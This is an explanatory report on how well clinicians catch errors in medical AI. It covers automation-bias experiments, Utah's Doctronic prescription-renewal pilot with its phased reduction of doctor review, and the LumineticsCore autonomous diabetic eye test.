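University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. Advice from a standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by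 11.3 points.

In the same year, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists graded how suspicious each image looked, with a suggested grade from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

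These drops look far worse than the one in Jabbour's experiment, but Jabbour's team compared biased advice with no advice, while Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong advice with right advice, which may itself have raised the readers' scores. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors who use AI, Sánchez (2026) adds that the system in Dratsch's experiment was simulated and was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment is good evidence that radiologists can be misled, but it does not provide a reliable estimate of how often this happens in a real screening programme.

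False alarms from AI swayed very experienced readers less than inexperienced ones in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans, with and without AI, for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. When the AI gave a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they read the same scans without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Each experience level had only three readers, so individual differences could explain part of the difference between groups.

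Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI in cases where the AI had missed a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers paid less visual attention to these cases. Clinicians could similarly overlook patients with sepsis who trigger no alert.

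### Wrong advice from chatbots

An LLM's diagnosis can come with a fluent argument, which might make its errors harder to resist. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a trial of this kind of advice with 44 doctors in Pakistan and set out the protocol in *Trust or Verify?*. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

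*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports that doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. The flawed group received faulty advice on only half of their cases, so if these scores average all six cases, the loss on the faulty ones was probably larger. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, although this was optional. They had over 12 minutes per case, so extreme haste is an unlikely explanation. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the training helped, only that it did not fully protect them.

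In some cases, doctors interpret the evidence correctly and defer to the AI anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports an experiment in which residents, who are doctors in specialist training, were given wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. They graded the images slightly less accurately, a change that could be due to chance, but their decisions about what to do next became significantly worse. In 19.4% of the cases where they had graded the image correctly, they still changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate, an error that a hospital would miss if it only checked whether its doctors could read the image.

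In the newer studies, as in the older ones, wrong advice made doctors' decisions worse. There is no single figure for how much worse, because the studies differ in their tasks, comparisons and share of planted errors. The problem may not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

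Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases with conventional resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. According to Sánchez, the median scores were 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 on its own scored 92%. The doctors may have asked GPT-4 the wrong questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations.

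### Reviewers who noticed the fault

Staff at a child-welfare hotline did better. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the workers in Allegheny County, in the United States, who decide whether to investigate calls about possible abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a statistical tool used official records on the family to give most cases a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

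A software fault then corrupted some of the inputs, for example by turning counts from a family's records into zeros, so the tool showed wrong scores. Workers followed the tool's recommendation less often when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Their decisions had changed noticeably after the tool arrived, so they weren't simply ignoring it. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* points out that workers could look up the correct information in the data systems.

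This evidence comes from real decisions about families, which is an advantage over studies that use written cases. But most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and the researchers did not choose which cases the fault affected. The task also differed from a radiologist's. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that studies of automation bias have mostly involved diagnosis, where there is a right answer to find. When people have to predict what someone will do, researchers have more often found algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes. Hotline workers may therefore have been more sceptical of their tool than radiologists are of theirs.

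People may also catch errors in one direction but miss them in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

Some successful uses of AI in routine care have included review by clinicians. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method, in which two radiologists read each one. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76). The trial is much stronger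 evidence than the small reading experiments, and it shows that radiologists with AI can outperform radiologists without it. But no group had its mammograms read by AI alone, so we can't tell how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught.

LLMs have also helped in some trials. NEJM Clinician reports that among 92 doctors who worked through five complex cases about treatment and testing, those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those without it. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial with real patients, researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but nobody had planted errors, so it doesn't show that the doctors would have caught any.

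### When review adds errors

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. A careful reviewer corrects 60 of the errors but wrongly overturns 18 of the 900 correct outputs, leaving 40 + 18 = 58 errors. A hurried reviewer who corrects only 20 and overturns the same 18 leaves 80 + 18 = 98. There would have been 100 errors without review, so the hospital has paid for 1,000 hurried reviews and prevented a net two errors.

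The result also depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose a better model gets only 10 outputs wrong, and the careful reviewer still catches 60% of the errors and overturns 2% of the correct outputs. She now removes six errors and adds about 20.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs in 1,000 | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
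| Careful | 100 | 60 | 18 | 58 |
| Hurried | 100 | 20 | 18 | 98 |
| None | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Careful | 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 |

Review reduces the number of errors only when *c* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of correct outputs she overturns. The careful reviewer breaks even when about 3% of outputs are wrong, and the hurried one when about 9% are. Below her break-even rate, each reviewer adds more errors than she removes.

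According to Medical Economics, an essay in *JAMA* makes a similar argument from studies in medicine and other fields: when AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, it also outperforms humans and AI together. However, the calculation treats all errors as equally serious. If one of the six errors the careful reviewer catches is a fatal dose, and the 20 she adds are unnecessary repeat tests, her review is well worth having. A hospital therefore needs to know which errors its reviewers catch as well as how many.

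### What changes the catch rate

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, write that catching errors depends on how detectable they are, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether she can respond effectively. They also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

Independent information makes errors easier to detect, but some kinds help more than others. The hotline workers could look up the facts that the software had got wrong. The radiologists in the mammography experiment had the image, which is also independent of the AI, but grading an image takes judgement, and a wrong suggestion can influence that judgement. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. Tambone, Campanozzi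 and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, argue that oversight requires a reviewer with the competence and independence to form her own view, not just the presence of a human.

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase over-reliance. A heavy workload is likely to have the same effect, since a doctor with 20 notes to sign has less time for each than a doctor with five.

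Skill in the task seems to help clinicians reject faulty advice more than general warnings about AI do. Very experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions less often than inexperienced ones, but still followed many. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

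The effect of rare errors is less clear. In the mammography experiment, 30% of the test suggestions were wrong, and in the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations in the flawed group were. Readers who meet an error every few cases have reason to be on guard, but they may stop checking after hundreds of correct outputs. Testing this properly would take many cases. If 1% of suggestions were wrong, a radiologist would have to read about 1,200 mammograms to meet 12 errors. How common the disease is may also matter. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that radiologists subconsciously change their threshold for reporting cancer when an AI has sorted the likely cases into one list.

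A reviewer could also record her own judgement before she sees the advice. She would then notice any disagreement, and the AI's answer could not influence her first impression. Sánchez describes this approach as a sensible form of reliance, but presents it as a framework that still needs testing. It also saves little time, because the doctor still has to reach her own diagnosis in every case.

Developers can build warnings into the software instead. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint from some of the researchers behind the Pakistani trial, 72 AI-trained doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light with an accuracy rating for each recommendation, which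 came from three LLMs from different model families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9. The method is cheap enough to use on every output, but the three LLMs are opaque themselves and may miss the same errors ChatGPT does. If they gave a wrong recommendation a green light, a doctor could be less careful than with no light.

Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that making users feel accountable for their decisions can also help. Hospitals could do this by asking doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation. Sánchez cites advice that the reason should not be that the system made the recommendation.

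### Can explanations restore oversight?

If reviewers miss errors because they can't see how a model reached its output, an explanation ought to help. For images, the explanation is often a heat map of the areas that most influenced the model.

Jabbour's team tested the idea by showing image-based explanations to about half of the clinicians. With the biased model, accuracy fell by 9.1 points when clinicians saw explanations and by 11.3 when they did not. This difference could easily be chance, although the trial can't rule out a benefit of up to about 7 points. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when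 they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it only to 88.5%.

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues called post-hoc explanations a false hope for health care and argued for testing the models thoroughly instead. A separate calculation produces these explanations after the model has given its output, and they only approximate what the model did. Sánchez adds that a small change in the input can change the explanation, and that two methods can explain the same prediction in contradictory ways. A doctor can't tell from a heat map that highlights the lower left lung whether the model responded to pneumonia there or to a flaw in the image. If she believes she can see pneumonia, she may take the map as confirmation.

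Defenders of explanations can reply that a heat map gives the doctor very little to check. Suppose the software instead lists a high blood marker and swollen legs as the reasons for a possible diagnosis of heart failure. The doctor can look at the patient's legs, and if they aren't swollen, she has found an error. Some evidence suggests that explanations can expose mistakes. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. Where both they and the AI had been wrong, seeing the explanation for the AI's wrong prediction moved them towards the right answer. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is weaker support than its title suggests, because the researchers tested only correct advice.

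The reply is convincing when an explanation points to evidence the reviewer can examine, but it doesn't show that adding an explanation to any opaque model restores oversight. Explanations from LLMs are a particular problem because the model generates them the same way it generates the diagnosis, one likely fragment at a time. It could invent the swollen legs too, and a doctor reviewing the case from her office may have no way to know.

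### Loss of skill

Regular use of AI may also weaken the skills reviewers need to notice errors. Sánchez found direct evidence of this in only one study, which Budzyń and colleagues conducted at four endoscopy centres in Poland. The centres had introduced AI that marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after.

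The doctors may have come to rely on the marks and looked less carefully without them. But the researchers did not assign procedures at random, so differences in patients or season could also explain some of the change. The study also does not show whether the loss lasts or occurs in other specialties. The loss has to be weighed against the benefit while the AI is running. In a randomised trial of similar software that Sánchez describes, the detection rate was 54.8% with AI and 40.4% without it.

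Even a modest loss could matter for oversight. If the careful reviewer's catch rate fell by about a fifth, as the Polish detection rate did, she would catch about 47 of the 100 wrong outputs instead of 60, and 71 errors would remain instead of 58. She would still sign every output, so the hospital's records would not show the change. Sánchez proposes regular checks of how well clinicians perform without AI, though researchers have yet to test whether these would make care safer.

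## Utah's trial of prescription renewals by AI

The clinicians in those experiments saw the AI's advice before it could affect a patient. In the American state of Utah, the health technology company Doctronic runs an AI system that renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Doctors there are due to reduce their checks in stages, while the AI's task stays the same. At first, a doctor must approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Later, doctors will check renewals only after they have gone out, and eventually they will check only a sample.

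When a prescription runs out of refills, the patient needs a prescriber to renew it, and some people go without their medicine while they wait. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presents the trial as a way to close such gaps. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed, and about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. Nobody yet knows how much of that share faster renewals would eliminate.

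### From the request to the pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) gives the fullest description of a renewal. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. Suppose a woman has run out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. She opens an account on Doctronic's website, and an outside company verifies her identity. Doctronic must tell her that she is dealing with generative AI and explain how to complain to the state.

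She then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug, the dose and the name, and checks the name against her verified identity. If it can't match them, it rejects her request. Otherwise, it searches Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy dispensing records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose, it sends her case to a doctor.

The AI then confirms how the patient takes the drug, what it is for and whether it is working. It asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent changes in her health and any blood tests she should have had, and compares her answers with clinical guidelines. If a renewal seems appropriate, the system authorises a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply and sends the renewal to her pharmacy. During the first phase, the renewal goes through a doctor before it reaches the pharmacy. The system must pass her case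 to a doctor if it is complicated or her answers conflict. Medical Economics (2026) reports that patients whose requests the AI doesn't clear can have a free video visit. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI.

The system may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance (a drug that the law restricts because people may misuse it). It may renew only drugs on an attached list. The list has 192 entries, though news reports give 190 or 191. It includes vitamins, allergy tablets, contraceptives, antidepressants and blood thinners, but no injectable drugs. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

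### What is known about the model

Doctronic told the state that it uses a "multi-agent" system, in which several AI components share the work, and that an LLM reviews every conversation for errors. It did not name the underlying models in its proposal or explain how they weigh a patient's answers, which makes an already complex system harder for outsiders to understand.

The company promised to log every decision point so that reviewers could trace the clinical reasoning. A log of the patient's answers and the system's conclusion is useful because it could reveal that the AI ignored a dangerous combination of drugs. But if an LLM wrote the reasons in the log, they don't record the calculation behind the decision.

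The model may also change during the trial. Doctronic plans to use clinical outcomes in further training, and its other founder, the physician Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. Tessa's upgrade showed the risk of such changes, yet the agreement does not require Doctronic to return to the first phase after changing its model. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes a similar warning from Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, about "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a system that has already passed its first, strictest examination.

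### Three phases

The agreement sets out the following schedule.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check | When they can catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Before the patient gets the drug |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | After the patient may have started taking it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Possibly weeks later, and only if the renewal is in the sample |

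Phase one requires prior approval, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Phases two and three use later review, at about level 7. The state has said that Doctronic must show consistent safety in each phase before it begins the next, so reaching 1,250 patients is not enough to complete the sequence.

Some press accounts describe the phases differently from the agreement. Becker's Hospital Review (*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*) and Medical Economics report that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, which would be a much stricter test than 250 patients in total. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, which would be looser than the agreement requires. The director of the state's AI office can amend the plan in writing, so it may have changed since the parties signed it.

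The third phase would find common faults but would often miss rare ones. Suppose the system issues 1,000 renewals in a month and 10 of them are wrong. A doctor who reviews a random 5% has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the 10 (1 − 0.95^10), and a doctor who reviews 10% has about a 65% chance. In either case, most patients with wrong renewals would hear nothing from the reviewer and would depend on the system's warnings, on their pharmacist or on noticing the problem themselves.

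### Who is responsible

The agreement makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system in all three phases. Injured patients keep their right to sue, and Doctronic must protect the two state agencies that signed the agreement against claims arising from the trial.

The state agreed not to enforce three sets of rules as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement. The first is the ban on practising without a licence, which software would otherwise break by authorising a prescription. The second covers parts of the telehealth law, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to the patient. The third covers professional conduct, and waiving it protects doctors who rely on the AI and are involved in a renewal only as the named prescriber. Drug Topics (2026) reports that new prescriptions carry the name of a Doctronic physician.

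This last waiver probably doesn't cover a doctor who carelessly reviews a renewal in phase one, because she does more than lend her name. In the later phases, a prescription can go out under the name of a doctor who has never seen it, and the licensing authority has promised not to discipline her for that. The company is then the only party clearly responsible for the decision to renew.

The agreement does not require Doctronic to carry insurance, though Becker's reports that the company has obtained malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. But when state officials read the company's terms of service, they found a statement that it could not be liable for malpractice, and a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would be $200 for almost everyone. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's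 *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the officials proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

Doctronic must report to the state every month on how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, any complaints, and any harm the company learns of. The reports must also include excerpts from a random sample of cases. A final report, due 30 days after the agreement ends, must include any lawsuits.

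### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small.

There are three figures in circulation for how often doctors agreed with the AI, and they count different things:

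- **91%** is the share of the AI's recommendations that the first doctor accepted. For the remaining 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.
- **97%** is the share that either the first doctor or a second one accepted.
- **99.2%** comes from an earlier study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which Doctronic's founders took part. It is the share of cases where the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's. Their leading diagnoses matched in only 81%.

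The urgent care study didn't test renewals. According to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), critics also point out that the finding of more than 99% had not gone through peer review.

The 97% figure is generous because the second review could only raise the agreement rate. A second doctor looked at the cases where the first had hesitated, and usually thought the renewal was fine. The published accounts don't mention a second look at the cases the first doctor had approved, where a more cautious colleague might have objected. The 91% figure is therefore better, but it still measures agreement between the AI and doctors employed or contracted by the company that sells it. The doctors also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a symptom, the reviewer might have no reason to ask either. Experiments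 on automation bias also suggest that some reviewers will accept a plausible recommendation too readily.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, instead describes the result as doctors agreeing with the AI as often as with each other. This is a fair response to the claim that 9% of the recommendations were errors, but it doesn't show whether the doctors or the AI were right. Finding that out would require following up on the patients.

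The AI passed 28 of every 100 requests to doctors, who thought that about 19 of them needed a doctor and about 9 did not. The state welcomed this caution in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. If Doctronic tunes the system to approve more requests, it will face the same trade-off as a hospital that raises its sepsis threshold.

### What a record without serious harm can show

About three months into the trial, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its AI and the doctors disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users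 unlikely.

Suppose that each of the 250 patients in phase one gets one renewal and none suffers serious harm. If the true rate of serious harm is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* renewals is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a rate of 1.2%, the chance of seeing none in 250 is 0.988^250, or about 5%, and at lower rates it is higher. By the usual 95% standard, the result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%, or 12 patients in every 1,000. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately the same limit. If there were no serious harm in 1,000 cases, the limit would fall to 0.3%, and showing that serious harm happens in fewer than one renewal in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without any.

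The actual rate is probably far below 1.2% for most of the drugs on the list, since the patients are already taking them. But the calculation assumes that somebody would notice and report each harm, and that later patients will resemble the first 250. Spread over 192 drugs, 250 patients come to little more than one per drug, so a fault that affects only people on one blood thinner could easily go unseen.

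Phase one has another weakness as a test because a doctor approves every renewal. If the AI recommends a dangerous renewal and the doctor stops it, the count of harms stays at zero. The count therefore measures the safety of the AI and the doctor together, but phase two removes the doctor's approval. The renewals that doctors stopped are better evidence for deciding whether to remove it, so it is important that someone outside the company rates them. The state has begun an independent review.

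### The licensing board asks for a suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, learned of the agreement only after the system was running. In a letter dated 20 April 2026 and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board asked the state to suspend the trial immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Its medical argument was that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to check whether the drug still works, whether the dose is still right and whether anything new makes the drug unsafe. Without such a check, the board argued, a patient who keeps getting renewals may spend months or years on the wrong treatment.

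The American College of Physicians took the same view, writing to the board's chair that renewals are often more complex than they first appear. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, told the state that it could not safely treat renewals as low-risk administrative work. Doctronic had argued in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the board described what a renewal ought to involve and Doctronic described what often happens in a busy practice. An AI that asks every patient about side effects could do better than busy practices often do and still fall short of what the board described.

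The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It said that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. It also said the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

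The first of these answers is a good reason not to stop phase one, but it does not apply to phases two and three, which were the point of the trial. The state also did not claim to have consulted the board before the launch. It has since changed its approach. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, told Fierce Healthcare that the office and the board had set up a joint working group, and in its slides the state asks the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

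### How much of the record the AI should see

Critics also objected that the AI works without the patient's full health record. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed a drug in March, but not that a blood test in April found failing kidneys or that a specialist told the patient in May to stop taking the drug.

State officials considered three options in their memo of 6 May. Option A would allow a renewal only if Doctronic obtained the patient's record from another provider or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment. Under option B, Doctronic would have to recommend one of these, but patients could decline both and give a reason. Option C would change nothing. The officials recommended option B.

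They argued that other prescribers often work with no more information than Doctronic has. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients they don't know, and covering doctors work through queues of requests with little time for each. A strict rule would also exclude some of the people the trial is meant to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

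The comparison with pharmacists is weak because an emergency refill is a stopgap, and the officials acknowledged that a full record matters most in long-term treatment. The 22% figure also overstates the drawback of option A, since people without a provider could take the free appointment instead. Finally, the officials relied partly on the doctor's review in phase one, but the record would be most valuable after that review ends.

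Their strongest argument was that the list already leaves out the riskiest drugs, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the memo's examples of useful test results include kidney function for metformin, a diabetes drug, and liver tests for statins, and both are on the list. The officials also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. For three listed drugs that prevent blood clots, they wanted questions about bleeding before every refill, a doctor's visit at about 90 days and current laboratory results on file. The state's slides list better access to records and clearer terms on liability among the changes to the trial, but don't include the new wording.

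### The position in December 2026

The latest public accounts still place Doctronic in phase one. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor had to approve every recommendation, but the Hungarian news site used percentages published in May and may not have had newer information. Even if Doctronic is still in phase one, 250 or more patients may have used the system, because the state can keep it in that phase until it is satisfied.

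The agreement's 12 months ended in October 2026. The state could extend it once, by up to another 12 months, but public accounts don't show whether it did. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state kept the programme after the board's protest and dropped two drugs from the list, though the state's slides mention only one. The Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

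Utah has approved three similar trials, which it announced on 5 October, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). One company, August AI, will also renew existing prescriptions, first with approval beforehand and later with review afterwards. Nolla Health goes further than Doctronic because its AI chooses a new treatment. It examines photographs of a patient's face and prescribes one of eight acne creams or gels.

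Nolla met the licensing board before the state gave its approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Its phases are shorter than Doctronic's. The first phase requires prior approval for 100 patients, the second reviews the next 400 afterward on a weekly basis, and the third checks at least 10% each month. Even if the first 100 patients had no serious harm, the true rate could still be up to 3%. That may be enough evidence for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness and peeling, but it would be a poor basis for loosening oversight of blood thinners.

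## A diabetic eye test that gives a diagnosis without a doctor

LumineticsCore was built from the start to work without a specialist, whereas doctors in Utah are due to phase out their checks of prescription renewals. It examines photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and reports whether a person with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist. Digital Diagnostics, a company in Iowa, originally sold it as IDx-DR. It falls in the American Medical Association's autonomous class because it interprets the images by itself.

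The test looks for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than 24,000 Americans lose some of their sight to it each year. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should. If a family doctor's staff can do the test during an ordinary visit, patients don't need a second appointment to find out whether they have a problem.

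### From the camera to the referral

The camera operator needs no experience of photographing eyes. In the trial that led to the test's authorisation, operators had four hours of training. They took two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision. Within seconds, software checked the field of view, focus, colour and exposure, and prompted the operator to retake the photographs if any of these was inadequate. After three failed attempts, the operator widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and could try three more times.

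Several detectors then search the photographs for signs of disease, including microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), bleeding and fatty deposits. Most are convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small calculations across every part of an image. The developers trained them on more than a million patches of retinal photographs. Another learned model combines the detectors' outputs, and a fixed threshold converts that model's output into one of two results. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, the doctor is told either to refer the patient to an eye care professional or to test again in 12 months.

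| Step | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|
| Taking the photographs | The photographs themselves |
| Checking their quality | The verdict, and whether the problem was the field of view or the image quality |
| Detecting signs of disease | Which signs the detectors look for, but not why a network took a certain spot for bleeding |
| Combining the outputs | The final result, but not how the learned model weighed the signs |
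| Referring the patient | The whole step, since the clinic's staff carry it out |

Part of this opacity comes from secrecy, because the company doesn't release its source code, although the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received a description of the algorithms. The rest comes from the networks' complexity, so publishing the code would not remove it. An eye specialist could still judge the photographs herself, but the clinic bought the test because a family doctor usually can't.

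### The trial behind the 2018 authorisation

In 2017, Abràmoff and his team enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten American primary care sites. After the AI test, professional photographers took wider, three-dimensional photographs and scans of the same eyes. Expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these without knowing the AI's results, and their grades served as the correct answers.

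Of the 819 people with both a usable AI result and a full expert grading, 198 had disease serious enough to refer. The AI detected 173 of them and missed 25, a sensitivity of 87%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 90%, or 91% after adjusting for the deliberate recruitment of high-risk patients. Sensitivity was above the 85% target, but its plausible range was 82% to 91%, so the true figure could be slightly below the target.

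The software could not use the photographs of 33 people, about 4% of those with an expert grading. Ten of the 33 had disease that needed referral. A clinic that treated "no result" as "no disease" would have missed all ten, so the instructions are to retest or refer anyone who gets no result.

Abràmoff founded IDx, the company that made the test and paid for the trial. An outside firm locked the software before the trial began and kept the results from IDx until the data were final, to limit the company's influence. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly detected only 33% to 73% of disease by the same grading scale. Those studies involved other patients, but they show that an ophthalmologist's examination, the alternative to the AI, can miss disease.

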